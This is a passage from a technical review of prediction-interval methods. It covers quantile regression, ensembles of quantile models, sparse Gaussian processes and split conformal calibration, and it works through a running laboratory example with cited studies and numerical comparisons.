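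Crossing is most common when a model estimates many quantiles at once. Chang (2025), in *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression*, estimates 100 quantiles of students' test scores given their earlier scores, and reports that crossing can affect more than 80% of cases. A 95% interval needs only two quantiles, which are far apart, so their estimates should cross much less often near the training data.

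The usual way to fix crossed quantiles is to sort the estimates at each input. Suppose the laboratory's model puts the median at 20.3 and the 75% quantile at 20.1 at x = 5, where the true values are 20 and 20.67. Swapping the two estimates reduces the total absolute error from 0.87 to 0.47. Chernozhukov and colleagues proved that, in general, the sorted curve is closer to the true one than the original was.

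Chang objects that sorted estimates no longer minimize the loss, and that a model which needs sorting in most cases has failed to learn the distribution. Chang's method instead fits all the quantiles together, constraining each to stay below the next at every training case. With 70,000 students and 100 quantiles, this requires nearly seven million constraints, which the method enforces through penalties that increase until the violations disappear. But in a simulation with a known answer, sorting was more accurate, with a root-mean-square error of 1.12 points against 3.56 for the constrained fit.

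Chang considers this drawback negligible given that the estimates are valid, since school tests have a measurement error of 10 to 15 points. However, sorting the quantiles also puts them in order, so the constraints add little for someone who only wants an interval. The constraints apply only at the training inputs, so quantiles can still cross elsewhere.

Some networks are built so that their quantiles cannot cross, for example by outputting the lowest quantile and then adding a positive step for each higher one. *Deep Distributional Learning with Non-crossing Quantile Network* (2025) shows the effect of such a constraint on simulated data, where nine quantile curves from an ordinary network cross and those from the constrained network do not. The forest's quantiles cannot cross either, because its running total of weights never falls.

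### Few values in the tails, and bounds that are too tight

An extreme quantile depends on the few measurements near it. If the laboratory has 400 measurements, it should expect only about ten above the true upper bound, scattered over the whole range of x. Koenker gives a formula for the variance of a quantile estimated from a large sample of n values,

τ (1 − τ) / (n f²)

where f is the probability density at the quantile. The density is low in the tails, and the formula divides by its square. With 100 measurements at x = 5, the estimated median has a standard deviation of 0.13 and the estimated 97.5% quantile 0.27. For the upper bound of a 99% interval, it is 0.49.

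Quantile regression is less precise here because it doesn't assume a shape for the noise distribution. If the laboratory correctly assumed normal noise, it would know its upper bound at x = 5 to within about 0.17, because every measurement would help to estimate the standard deviation. Quantile regression would need about 2.4 times as many measurements to match that precision.

A more systematic fault is that the bounds fit the training data too closely. Koenker shows that a linear model with p parameters leaves between τn − p and τn of its n training values strictly below the fitted quantile. For a straight line fitted to 400 measurements at τ = 0.975, that is 388 to 390 values. The share of training values inside the interval is therefore close to nominal almost automatically, so checking it shows nothing about new data. A large enough network could even run both bounds through every training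 value, giving zero loss and zero interval width at those points.

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, proved that the problem exists even for a linear model of the right form with more data than parameters. For d inputs and n training cases, with d/n small, a quantile fitted at a level α above one half has a true coverage of roughly

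α − (α − ½) d/n

whatever the distribution of the noise. With 100 inputs and 1,000 cases, the fitted 97.5% quantile is really above only about 92.8% of new values. If the lower bound is off by the same amount, the 95% interval covers 85.5%.

Bai and colleagues also propose fitting at a higher level to compensate. By their formula, a model with 100 inputs and 5,000 cases should aim for 98.5% to get 97.5%. With only 1,000 cases, no level below 100% would be enough. *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression* (2025) describes another correction, which makes the model overfit the new case as it does the training cases. This removes the bias, but needs a random draw to reach the target level exactly. The paper also notes that intervals can cover too much, although in most settings they cover too little.

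These results are for linear models, and flexible models have no formula as simple. Lawal and colleagues found that average coverage on familiar data was 93% for the forest, 90% for the network and 81% for the boosted trees. The standard remedy is conformalised quantile regression, which moves both bounds by an amount learned from held-out errors.

A quantile model can also be too inflexible. If the laboratory regularizes it so heavily that it ignores x, its bounds are the quantiles of all the measurements pooled, about 10 and 30. Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, recommend first fitting an ordinary model for the mean, then fitting the quantiles to that model's errors. Even if the quantile model ignores x, it then gives a constant margin around the predicted mean, which happens to be correct for the laboratory.

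### Noise without ignorance

The bounds estimate the quantiles of the measured value at a given x, so they describe the aleatoric uncertainty but not the epistemic part. For a linear model, Koenker's theory gives standard errors for the fitted quantiles, but the interval does not include them. The user therefore cannot tell from the interval whether a bound is based on hundreds of nearby measurements or lies far outside the data. Meinshausen makes the related point that a quantile model used to detect outliers can flag a value of y that is unusual for its x, but not an unusual x.

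However, within the range of the data, the bounds widen to cover a poor fit, as the ensemble's variance output does. Suppose the last leaf of the laboratory's tree model holds the measurements with x between 9 and 10. The true mean rises from 28 to 30 across this leaf, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The middle 95% of the values therefore runs from about 27 to 31, a little wider than the noise alone would require.

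Every input above 10 falls in this leaf, so at x = 14 the tree model again returns about [27, 31], while the true value is 38. The interval has the right width for x = 9.5 but is too low for inputs beyond the data. It contains about 16% of new measurements at x = 11 and about 0.1% at x = 12. Different settings would not fix this in a forest, because its bounds are always training values and none of the laboratory's measurements is likely to be near 38.

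Lawal and colleagues saw this freezing on real benchmarks. For the simulated buildings on which the deep ensemble had continued the trend, the forest predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kWh/m² at 40% glazing, the same value it had learned at 25%. The actual average was 25.4. The 95% intervals of the forest and of the boosted trees each contained 2% of the true values. On a dataset of yacht hulls, where water resistance climbs steeply at high speed, the intervals from every tree-based method contained none of the true values.

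The quantile network does somewhat better, because a ReLU network continues in a straight line. Suppose its bounds at x = 10 are 28 and 32, and both continue with a slope of 0.625, which is too flat, like the ensemble's slopes. At x = 14 the interval is [30.5, 34.5]. It has moved toward the true value of 38, but it is still 4 wide and misses by 3.5. It stops containing the true line at about x = 11.5, a little earlier than the ensemble's interval.

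A network's interval can widen outside the data if the two lines happen to diverge, for example because the noise was growing towards the edge. This widening extrapolates a trend in the noise and does not reflect how little the network has learned about the region. The lines can just as easily converge. If the lower bound rises with a slope of 1 and the upper bound with a slope of 0.5, the interval shrinks from a width of 4 at x = 10 to zero at x = 18, where the bounds cross. Sorting the bounds would keep them in order beyond that point, but the interval at x = 17 would still be only 0.5 wide.

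### Ensembles of quantile regressors

One remedy is to train an ensemble of quantile models. The distance between each model's bounds measures the noise, and the disagreement between models measures the epistemic uncertainty that a single model misses. Ansari, Seidel and Babaei (2025), in *Uncertainty separation via ensemble quantile regression*, argue that such an ensemble is also simpler to train than a deep ensemble, because the pinball loss is less sensitive to the starting weights and learning rate than the Gaussian likelihood.

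Ensemble disagreement and the gap between quantile bounds each mix the two kinds of uncertainty. Members trained on small subsamples can fit the noise differently, and their disagreement then looks epistemic. Where there are no data, the bounds are arbitrary, and a wide gap between them looks aleatoric. To separate the two kinds, Ansari and colleagues combine both measures into one map, run new simulations wherever the total is high, retrain, and repeat. The uncertainty that disappears with more data is epistemic, and the rest is aleatoric.

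They tried this on a mathematical function with two regions of missing data and two of added noise. After two rounds, only the noisy regions remained on the uncertainty map. They also tried it on a simulated robot arm with no noise, after removing part of one joint's range from the training data. The ensemble wrongly predicted noise there, but the error disappeared after four rounds. Both tests were simulations in which new data were available for any input, and they mapped the uncertainty without measuring coverage. In the laboratory, the procedure amounts to measuring y at x = 14, which would help but is not always possible.

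Without new data, an ensemble of quantile networks has the same weakness as the deep ensemble. If its members are as flat beyond x = 10 as the five networks in the previous section, and their centres differ by as much, combining the two variances gives the same interval at x = 14, about 29.6 to 36.4.

Azizi and colleagues add the two parts in a different way. Their method, CLEAR, computes

prediction ± (γ₁ × noise margin + γ₂ × spread margin)

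The noise margin comes from quantile regression on the errors, and the spread margin comes from models trained on resampled data. CLEAR uses held-out data to choose the ratio of the weights, γ₂/γ₁, that minimizes the pinball loss, then sets γ₁ to bring coverage to the nominal level. In simulations by Azizi and colleagues, quantile regression alone, even averaged over 100 resamples, covered too little where data were sparse and outside the data's range. The calibrated spread alone covered slightly too little where data were plentiful and gave much too wide intervals outside the data's range. CLEAR's coverage stayed near the target throughout.

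The laboratory's numbers show why this success may not carry over. The noise margin is 1.96 everywhere. The spread margin, 1.96 times the standard deviation of the five means, is 0.37 at x = 5 and 2.77 at x = 14. If the two weights are equal, calibration at x = 5 sets both to 0.84, and the interval at x = 14 is 33 ± 4.0, which just misses 38. A spread weight 1.7 times the noise weight would reach it. But after calibration, both ratios give the same interval at x = 5. The only held-out evidence for choosing between them comes from small differences in spread between inputs inside the range, and these may be a poor guide to x = 14.

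On 17 real datasets with random splits, quantile regression on the raw values gave intervals 28.3% wider than CLEAR's at the same coverage, while quantile regression on the errors gave intervals only 3% wider. So most of the gain over ordinary quantile regression came from fitting the errors, and the spread between models added little on data similar to the training data.

The fitted weights may also be unreliable for judging which kind of uncertainty is larger. For house prices in Ames, Iowa, with all the features and a fifth of the training data, the spread term was 250 times the noise term. Azizi and colleagues interpreted this as uncertainty due to a lack of data. But houses with the same recorded features sell for different prices, so it seems more likely that the spread term also captured noise.

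The choice of base model matters more than the formula for combining the models. If the laboratory trains boosted trees on many resamples of 400 measurements, the last leaf of each model holds about 40 values. The centres of these leaves differ by only about 0.2 between resamples, whether x is 11, 14 or 100. The error at x = 14 is 9, so covering it would take an enormous weight on the spread, which would make the intervals inside the data too wide to be useful.

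## Building intervals with sparse Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process widens its interval as the query moves away from the training data, based on a similarity measure that the user chooses. Deep ensembles and quantile regression have no such measure, so their intervals can stay narrow far from the training data.

Formally, a Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. At any finite set of inputs, the function's values have a joint normal distribution. A prior mean m and a kernel k(x, x′) determine this distribution completely. The kernel gives the covariance between the function's values at x and x′, so it expresses assumptions such as smoothness. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel:

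k(x, x′) = s² exp( −(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²) )

The signal variance s² sets how far the function tends to deviate from the prior mean. The length-scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation between its values falls as inputs move apart. With ℓ = 2, the correlation between two values is 0.88 at a distance of 1, 0.61 at 2 and 0.14 at 4.

### Exact prediction and its cost

Let **k** be the list of covariances between a new input x and the N training inputs, K the N × N matrix of covariances among the training inputs, σ² the noise variance and I the identity matrix. The measurements y and the function's value at x are jointly normal, so the standard rule for conditioning normal variables gives the prediction for a new measurement:

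mean = m + **k**ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(y − m)

variance = s² − **k**ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹**k** + σ²

The predictive mean is the prior mean plus a weighted sum of the measurements' deviations from it. The predictive variance is the signal variance s², minus an amount that depends on the nearby data, plus the noise variance. Suppose the laboratory uses a prior mean of 20, a signal variance of 4 and a noise variance of 1. One measurement at x = 5 reduces the function's variance there from 4 to 0.8. After 25 measurements at x = 5, the variance is 0.04, and the 95% interval for the next measurement there is ± 2.00.

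The variance formula does not contain y. Large errors near the query therefore leave the interval unchanged, unless they change the constants s², ℓ and σ². Users normally choose these constants by maximizing the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the measurements averaged over all functions:

log p(y) = −½ (y − m)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(y − m) − ½ log det(K + σ²I) + constant

The first term measures how well the model fits the data. The second penalizes models flexible enough to fit almost anything.

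Fitting an exact Gaussian process to N cases requires factorizing an N × N matrix at every evaluation. This takes about N³/3 operations, so doubling the data multiplies the time by eight. Memory grows with N². The largest dataset in *Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* (Wenger, Wu and colleagues, 2024) has 1.84 million cases, and its matrix would fill 27 terabytes at eight bytes per number.

### Inducing points

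When a function is smooth, neighbouring measurements are largely redundant. A sparse Gaussian process takes advantage of this by summarizing all N measurements through the function's values at M inducing points, where M is much smaller than N.

If the laboratory knew these values exactly, it could predict the function at any x by the same conditioning rule, with an M × M matrix and no noise. Let **c** be the covariances between x and the inducing points, and C the covariances among the inducing points. The function's variance at x would be

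r(x) = s² − **c**ᵀC⁻¹**c**

This leftover variance is zero at an inducing point and rises to s² far from all of them. Since the laboratory does not know the values exactly, the method gives them a normal distribution q with mean **a** and covariance S. The prediction for a new measurement becomes

mean = m + **c**ᵀC⁻¹(**a** − m)

variance = σ² + r(x) + **c**ᵀC⁻¹SC⁻¹**c**

The last term is the uncertainty about the inducing values, carried over to x. Together with r(x), it makes up the function variance v(x), the epistemic part of the interval.

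The remaining problem is to choose q without handling the N × N matrix. Titsias solved it in 2009 with a lower bound on the marginal likelihood, which Bauer, van der Wilk and Rasmussen (2016), in *Understanding Probabilistic Sparse Gaussian Process Approximations*, derive as follows. Let f be the function's values at the training inputs and u its values at the inducing points. The true posterior over both is expensive, so Titsias approximated it by p(f | u) q(u), which assumes that the data affect f only through u. For any q, the logarithm of p(y) is at least the average, under this approximation, of

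log [ p(y | f) p(f | u) p(u) / ( p(f | u) q(u) ) ]

The factor p(f | u), which contains the slow-to-compute inverse, cancels. The gap between the bound and log p(y) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the approximation and the true posterior. Raising the bound by changing q therefore brings the approximation closer to the true posterior.

With normal noise, the best q has a closed form. Let Q be the part of K that the inducing points can reproduce. The bound is then the log-density of y under a normal distribution with covariance Q + σ²I, minus a penalty of Σ r(xᵢ) / (2σ²). The penalty discourages inducing points that leave much variance unexplained at the training inputs. Training takes time proportional to NM² and memory proportional to NM.

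In 2013 Hensman, Fusi and Lawrence removed the dependence on N from each training step. They kept q as a set of adjustable parameters, which turns the bound into a sum over cases:

Σᵢ [ log N(yᵢ; μ(xᵢ), σ²) − v(xᵢ)/(2σ²) ] − KL( q(u) ‖ p(u) )

Here N(y; μ, σ²) is the normal density and μ(x) the predicted mean. The sum over a random batch of cases, scaled up to the size of the dataset, is an unbiased estimate of the full sum. Each step then takes time proportional to M³ and memory proportional to M², plus a small amount for the batch. With 1.84 million cases and 1,024 inducing points, Titsias's method needs a matrix of about 15 gigabytes, while the covariance S takes about 8 megabytes. A full pass through the data still takes longer on a larger dataset.

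### Reversion to the prior

Suppose the laboratory's last inducing point is at x = 10, with a function value of 30 and negligible uncertainty. The prior mean is 20, the length-scale 2 and the noise variance 1. The query at x = 14 is two length-scales away, so its correlation with the inducing point is 0.135 and the predicted mean is 20 + 0.135 × 10 = 21.4. Although the measurements rise steadily towards 30, the prediction has returned most of the way to the prior mean. Adding a second inducing point at x = 8, with a value of 26, would change the prediction by less than 0.01.

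The leftover variance at x = 14 is 98% of the signal variance, so the interval depends almost entirely on s²:

- With s² = 4, the interval is [17.0, 25.7], which misses 38 by more than 12.
- With s² = 100, the interval is [1.8, 40.9]. It contains 38, but it is about twice as wide as the function's whole range between x = 0 and x = 10.

The wide interval resembles the "correct but useless" ones that Lawal and colleagues got on the ship-compressor data. But its width stops growing a few length-scales from the data, while the true line keeps rising and leaves the interval just past x = 15. With s² = 4, the line leaves the interval before x = 11, sooner than it does for the ensemble or the quantile network.

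The measurements support the larger value of s². With s² = 4, a function value of 30 would be five standard deviations from the prior mean, which the marginal likelihood would penalize heavily. The marginal likelihood would probably also favour a longer length-scale, so the predictions would follow the trend a little further beyond the data. But these constants are fitted to data between x = 0 and x = 10, and using them at x = 14 assumes that they still hold there.

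The prediction depends strongly on the kernel. The kernel a + b x x′, with positive constants a and b, allows only straight lines. With 400 measurements spread evenly from 0 to 10, it gives about 38 ± 2.0 at x = 14. Two inducing points reproduce the exact result, because two values determine a line. A user who expects a trend can build it into the prior this way. The squared exponential kernel suits quantities that vary around a stable level, where the average is a sensible guess far from the data.

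### Noise estimates that are too low or too high

A sparse approximation also changes how a model divides the total variance between noise and function. Snelson and Ghahramani's fully independent training conditional (FITC), proposed in 2006, makes one kind of error. It treats the leftover variance r(xᵢ) at each training input as additional independent noise instead of penalizing it, as Titsias's method does.

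Bauer and colleagues found that this leads FITC to underestimate σ², sometimes severely. The optimizer can put inducing points beside measurements that lie close to the fitted curve, where the extra noise r(x) vanishes. Measurements far from the curve get a large r(x), which accounts for their errors, so σ² can shrink. On 100 points from a one-dimensional test set, an exact Gaussian process estimated a noise standard deviation of 0.274. The solution with the best FITC objective value had σ² near zero, although its curve did not pass through every point.

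The variational bound errs in the other direction. Setting the derivative of Hensman's objective with respect to σ² to zero gives

σ² = average over the training cases of [ (yᵢ − μ(xᵢ))² + v(xᵢ) ]

With too few inducing points, the curve cannot follow the function, so the squared errors contain signal as well as noise. The leftover variance in v(x) also adds to the noise estimate. Suppose the laboratory's curve misses the true function by 0.5 (root mean square) and v(x) averages 0.25. The noise estimate is then about 1.5 instead of 1, and the interval at x = 5 is about ± 2.6 instead of ± 2.0.

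Bauer and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated robot arm with 32 inputs, using 40 inducing points. An exact Gaussian process, fitted to 2,048 of the 7,168 cases, estimated a noise standard deviation of 0.196, while FITC estimated 0.004. Started at random, the variational method estimated 1 and had a test error of 0.979, against 0.212 for FITC, so it had treated nearly all the variation as noise. When it started from FITC's solution, it estimated 0.213 and had the same error as FITC. Its bound was also much better there, so the optimizer had failed to find the good solution from the random start.

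Bauer and colleagues recommend the variational method, with careful initialization. Adding an inducing point never makes its bound worse, and placing one at every training input recovers the exact model. With FITC, an extra inducing point can make the objective worse. FITC also matches the exact model when every training input has an inducing point, but other solutions score better on its objective. When Bauer and colleagues started FITC at the exact solution for 100 points, the optimizer moved away from it, placed inducing points on top of each other and lowered the negative log marginal likelihood from 33.9 to 28.4. A lower value is normally better, but here the approximation got worse.

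### Why the function variance comes out too small

Four years later, Jankowiak, Pleiss and Gardner (2020), in *Parametric Gaussian Process Regressors*, traced a related fault to a mismatch between training and prediction. The variance of a prediction is the noise variance σ² plus the function variance v(x), but Hensman's objective divides the squared error by σ² alone. Suppose σ² is 1 and a measurement lies 2 away from the predicted mean. Raising v(x) from 0 to 1 lowers the objective by 0.5, even though the wider distribution fits the measurement better. If the objective used the predictive variance, the same change would raise it by 0.65. In Hensman's objective, only the Kullback–Leibler term keeps v(x) from shrinking further.

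On many datasets, nearly all of the predictive variance is noise that is the same for every input. Jankowiak and colleagues tested this on 12 datasets with about 10,000 to a million cases. Hensman's method improved log-likelihood by only about 0.05 per case over a version that ignored the uncertainty about the inducing values.

Jankowiak and colleagues proposed training on the log-density of each measurement under the full predictive distribution, plus a regularizer. Their method had the best average rank on likelihood among six methods, 1.17 against 4.33 for Hensman's, and most of its predictive variance came from the function. It also had a better likelihood than the exact Gaussian process on most datasets. They suggest that this is partly because it can represent noise that varies with the input.

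This method can underestimate σ², as FITC does. Like a deep ensemble with a variance output, it can also predict a large variance where the data are hard to fit, which reduces the penalty for errors in the mean. The variant most like Hensman's method had the best likelihood but the worst average rank on root-mean-square error. Using separate inducing points for the mean and the variance largely solved this problem.

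In *Sparse Gaussian Processes Revisited*, Rossi, Heinonen and colleagues (2021) also preferred FITC's objective, provided that the inducing locations and kernel constants have their own priors. They argue that the variational method predicted better in earlier work, despite having a less accurate predictive distribution than FITC, because its penalty prevented overfitting. The priors make that penalty unnecessary.

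Their advice and that of Bauer and colleagues conflict less than they seem to, because the aims differ. Bauer and colleagues wanted a faithful approximation of the exact model, with a σ² that can be read as noise. Jankowiak and colleagues and Rossi and colleagues wanted accurate predictions. For prediction intervals, the average coverage can look correct even when the model divides the variance wrongly between noise and function. Suppose the correct total variance is 4 in a region with few data, where a tenth of the laboratory's queries fall, and 1 elsewhere. A model that treats all the variance as constant noise would learn a variance of about 1.3 and give 95% intervals of ± 2.23 everywhere. Its coverage would be 97.5% in the region with plenty of data and 73.6% in the sparse region, which averages to 95.1%.

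### An inducing point with no data nearby

The variational method can also be overconfident at the inducing points. Wenger and colleagues say this happens because the method treats inducing values as "virtual observations". The formula for the best q shows how this leads to overconfidence.

Suppose the laboratory has 100 measurements at x = 10, averaging 30, and badly places its only inducing point at x = 14. Take s² = 4, with the other constants as before. The approximation treats the function's deviation from the prior mean at x = 10 as exactly 0.135 times the deviation at x = 14, although the two are only weakly correlated. Every measurement then counts as independent evidence about the value at x = 14, and the variance there falls to 0.48, compared with 3.93 under the exact method. Fitting a deviation of 10 at x = 10 also forces a much larger deviation at x = 14. The approximation's interval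 at x = 14 is therefore 85 ± 2.4, while the exact method gives [17.0, 25.7] and the true value is 38.

An optimizer would normally move this inducing point towards the data, because the penalty for leftover variance would be enormous. With many inputs, however, there may be too few inducing points to stay close to all the data. Wenger and colleagues tested this by fitting 64 inducing points to 500 random cases with between 1 and 25 inputs. As the number of inputs grew, the optimized points lay further from the nearest case, measured in length-scales. With only four inputs, the function variance at these points was already a very small part of the total, and the fitted noise was too large, which made up for it.

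This explains how the variational method can overestimate noise and still be overconfident. Its noise estimate is too large everywhere and its function variance too small, so the interval doesn't widen at inputs where it should.

### Counting the uncertainty from skipped computation

Any computationally practical method uses only part of the information in the data. *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes* (Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues, 2022) proposes adding the uncertainty from the missing computation to the variance.

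Their method conditions the exact model on a limited number of weighted sums of the measurements. The laboratory could, for example, reduce 400 measurements to 20 sums and apply the exact formulas to those. The sums contain no information beyond the measurements, so the variance can never be smaller than the exact one. The difference between the two variances is the computational uncertainty. It is large near measurements that have little weight in the chosen sums, and it shrinks to zero as the number of sums approaches N.

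The 2022 method takes time proportional to N² for each sum. It had lower error and better likelihood than Hensman's method on every dataset that Wenger and colleagues tested with the same inducing points, although they had chosen the kernel constants to suit Hensman's. In the 2024 version, each measurement belongs to only one sum, and the method learns the weights along with the kernel constants. On parallel hardware, its time then grows linearly with N. The table gives the negative log-likelihood on test data from the 2024 experiments (lower is better). The 2024 method used 512 sums, and the two inducing-point methods used 1,024 inducing points.

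| Dataset | Cases | Exact | Titsias | Hensman | Computation-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinsons | 5,288 | −3.65 | −3.25 | −2.86 | −3.45 |
| Bike | 15,642 | −3.47 | −3.02 | −2.26 | −2.44 |
| Protein | 41,157 | – | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| KEGGu | 57,248 | – | −0.71 | −0.71 | −0.69 |
| Road | 391,387 | – | – | 0.15 | −0.29 |
| Power | 1,844,352 | – | – | −2.10 | −2.10 |

The gain is large on Road and absent on Power. Although the likelihoods on Power were the same, the computation-aware method's 95% intervals had coverage closer to 95%. Training took about four and a half hours, compared with just over five for Hensman's method. On Bike, Titsias's older method was clearly the better approximation, so it is worth trying wherever the data fit in memory.

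The computation-aware method cannot train on small batches, so datasets with more than a million cases need larger graphics processors. It also works only with normal noise. For fixed kernel constants, its interval is guaranteed to be at least as wide as the exact Gaussian process would give, but the exact interval can itself be wrong. If the laboratory uses s² = 4, the exact interval at x = 14 is still [17.0, 25.7]. The method corrects the approximation error, but its predictions still revert to the prior.

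### Random features and learned features

The random-feature method approximates the kernel itself instead of using inducing points. It replaces the kernel with D randomly chosen cosine functions of the input, which turns the Gaussian process into a linear model with D weights. This takes time proportional to ND² for N measurements. When there are many more measurements than weights, the data determine all the weights closely, so the function variance becomes small even far from the data. This weakness is known as variance starvation.

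A deep kernel applies the Gaussian process to the output of a neural network, so the kernel compares g(x) with g(x′), where g is the learned feature map. This helps with inputs such as images, for which distances between raw pixels mean little. However, the interval now depends on distances between features, and the network may place very different inputs close together. Suppose the laboratory's network has units that level off, so that its features are the same at x = 14 as at x = 10. The Gaussian process then computes a distance of zero between the two inputs and returns 30 ± 2.0 at x = 14, with no sign that this input is unfamiliar.

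Training does little to prevent this, because the training loss favours separating inputs only where that improves the fit. A property with no effect on y in the training data can therefore disappear from the features, and a query that is unusual only in that property then looks ordinary. Jordahn and colleagues found that a network trained to predict the mean could similarly discard the information that determines the scatter. One remedy is to constrain the layers so that inputs that are far apart have features that are far apart, though this makes the network somewhat less flexible.

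On data similar to the training data, the training objective affects how well deep kernels perform. Jankowiak and colleagues predicted the length of car trips in three cities. A deep kernel trained on the full predictive distribution was the best calibrated overall. A deep kernel trained with Hensman's objective did no better than Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off units of an ordinary network and uses the spread of 50 predictions.

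Deep Gaussian processes stack several sparse Gaussian processes, each taking the previous one's output as input. Van der Lende, Ferrao and Müller-Hof (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Gaussian Processes*, tested two versions on a protein dataset of 45,730 cases. The ordinary version trains on a variational bound. The deep sigma point process trains directly on the predictive likelihood and passes a few learned points through the layers instead of random samples. Averaged over nominal levels, coverage differed from the nominal level by 13.2 percentage points for the ordinary version, 2.6 for the sigma point version and 11.2 for a deep ensemble.

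When van der Lende and colleagues corrupted the inputs with noise, missing values or outliers, the ensemble's gap stayed near 11 points. The sigma point version's gap grew but was still the smallest at most levels of corruption. The ensemble may have been a weak baseline, since its mean absolute error was 5.5 ångströms for a quantity that ranges from 0 to 21.

### Sparse Gaussian processes for quantiles

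All of these methods assume normal noise, which gives symmetric intervals. Quantile regression avoids that assumption but leaves out epistemic uncertainty. In *Sequential Sparse Gaussian Process Quantile Regression*, Nicolas and Le Maître (2026) combine the two approaches by putting the Gaussian process prior on the quantile function.

Fitting a quantile with a sparse Gaussian process requires a probability model whose most likely value is the quantile. The method uses the asymmetric Laplace distribution, whose log-density is minus the pinball loss divided by a scale α, plus a constant. Fitting then means minimizing the pinball loss with a penalty from the kernel. The posterior no longer has a closed form, so the method approximates it with a normal distribution centered at its peak and matched to the curvature there. This leaves M inducing values to optimize, whereas the number of parameters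 in a variational method with a full covariance matrix grows with M².

The variance of the estimated quantile has the same two parts as before, and Nicolas and Le Maître compare them to choose the algorithm's next step. If the leftover variance, averaged over the input space, is larger, the algorithm adds an inducing point. If the uncertainty about the inducing values is larger, it runs the simulator again, mostly at inputs where that uncertainty is high. On a one-dimensional test function, this rule gave an average of 11 inducing points for 300 observations and 21 for 30,000. Its error was at most 7% higher than with the best fixed number of inducing points, which one can find only if the true quantile is known.

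In a test on a simulated container ship, the method estimated the 90% quantile of the peak vertical acceleration at the bow for each speed and heading, given errors in the wave forecast. The alternative, quantile kriging, repeats the simulation many times at each condition and interpolates the observed quantiles. With 500 simulated half-hours, kriging's error was 1.6 to 2.5 times the new method's. With 2,000, kriging with 50 repeats per condition was as accurate as the new method.

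The model's estimated uncertainty may be unreliable, however, because the asymmetric Laplace distribution is used to obtain the pinball loss and rarely describes real noise. If the laboratory has 100 measurements at x = 5 and a weak prior, the curvature formula, with α set to its most likely value, gives a standard deviation of 0.10 for the estimated 97.5% quantile. Koenker's formula gives 0.27, which is the actual variation from one sample to another. The model's uncertainty may still rank inputs well enough to choose the next simulation, which is its main use in the algorithm, but adding it to an interval would widen the interval too little.

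A 95% interval also needs two quantiles, which can cross if they are fitted separately. Nicolas and Le Maître leave the joint estimation of several quantiles to future work.

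## Correcting intervals on held-out data

Intervals from all three families can have the wrong coverage even on inputs that resemble the training data. Networks can fit noise and predict too small a variance, quantile bounds can overfit the training data, and a sparse Gaussian process can model signal as noise. Conformal calibration corrects the average coverage without changing the model.

### The procedure

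Split conformal calibration, the most widely used version, has four steps:

1. Set some measurements aside as a calibration set and train the model on the rest.
2. Give each calibration case a score that is larger when the prediction is worse. The simplest score is the absolute error, the distance between the prediction and the measurement.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1) × level, rounded up. Call it q.
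4. For a new input, return every value whose score would be at most q. With absolute errors, this is the prediction ± q.

With 99 calibration cases and a 90% level, q is the 90th smallest error, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. At a 95% level, it is the 95th smallest.

If the laboratory sets aside 99 of its 400 measurements and the 95th smallest absolute error on them is 2.1, its 95% interval is the prediction ± 2.1 at every input.

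If the calibration set is too small, it has no error at the required position. With 18 cases and a 95% level, q would be the 19th smallest error, but there are only 18. *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates* (2026) sets q to infinity in this situation, which preserves the guarantee but makes the interval useless. A finite 95% interval needs at least 19 cases, and with exactly 19, q is the largest error.

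### Why exchangeability gives the guarantee

Because the model is fixed after training, the scores of the 99 calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable if the cases themselves are. The new score is then equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions when the scores are sorted. The interval contains the new measurement exactly when the new score is among the 90 smallest, which has probability 90/100. Given exchangeability, this holds for any model and any noise distribution.

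The n + 1 in the third step counts the new case. With 100 calibration cases, taking the 90th smallest error would give coverage of only 90/101, or 89.1%, so the rule takes the 91st.

If no two scores are equal, coverage exceeds the nominal level by at most 1/(n + 1). Ties can push coverage above that limit. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019) saw this in *Conformalized Quantile Regression* on two datasets of Facebook comment counts, where the corrected intervals from their forests had coverage that was too high.

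The argument fails if the model has trained on the calibration cases, because its errors on them are then smaller than its errors on new cases. When Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021) calibrated on the training data in *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems*, coverage fell sharply for some models.

The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets, and a laboratory has only one. If its errors are normal with standard deviation 1, its real coverage is 96.4% when q happens to be 2.1 and 92.8% when q is 1.8. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* gives the exact distribution of this coverage, a beta distribution that depends only on n and the level. For 99 cases at the 95% level, it implies a 17% chance that the real coverage is below 93% and a 2.5% chance that it is below 90%. With 1,000 cases and a 90% level,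 coverage is typically between 88% and 92%, so the tutorial suggests about 1,000 cases for most purposes.

### Scaling by the model's standard deviation

A constant margin fits poorly when the noise varies. Suppose the laboratory's noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 for x below 5 and 1.5 above it, with equal numbers of measurements on each side. A margin of ± 2.47 would give 95% coverage on average, but it would contain practically every measurement below 5, where ± 0.98 would give 95%, and only 90% of those above 5.

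For models that return a standard deviation σ(x), such as deep ensembles and Gaussian processes, a better score is the absolute error divided by σ(x). The interval becomes μ(x) ± qσ(x), where q replaces the usual 1.96. It is wider where the predicted uncertainty is larger, and the proof is unchanged because σ(x) is also fixed after training. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Image Regression Models* (2026) recommends this kind of scaling for an emulator of fusion experiments, because plain conformal intervals have the same width for every input.

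The sparse Gaussian process with too few inducing points, from the previous section, gave an interval that was too wide. Its noise estimate was 1.5 instead of 1, and its interval at x = 5 was ± 2.6. Its actual errors, which combine the noise with the error in the fitted curve, have a standard deviation of 1.12. Calibration would give a q of about 1.66 and shrink the interval to ± 2.2. *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation* (2026) applies the same correction to Gaussian processes in chemistry, where the model is nearly certain to be somewhat misspecified.

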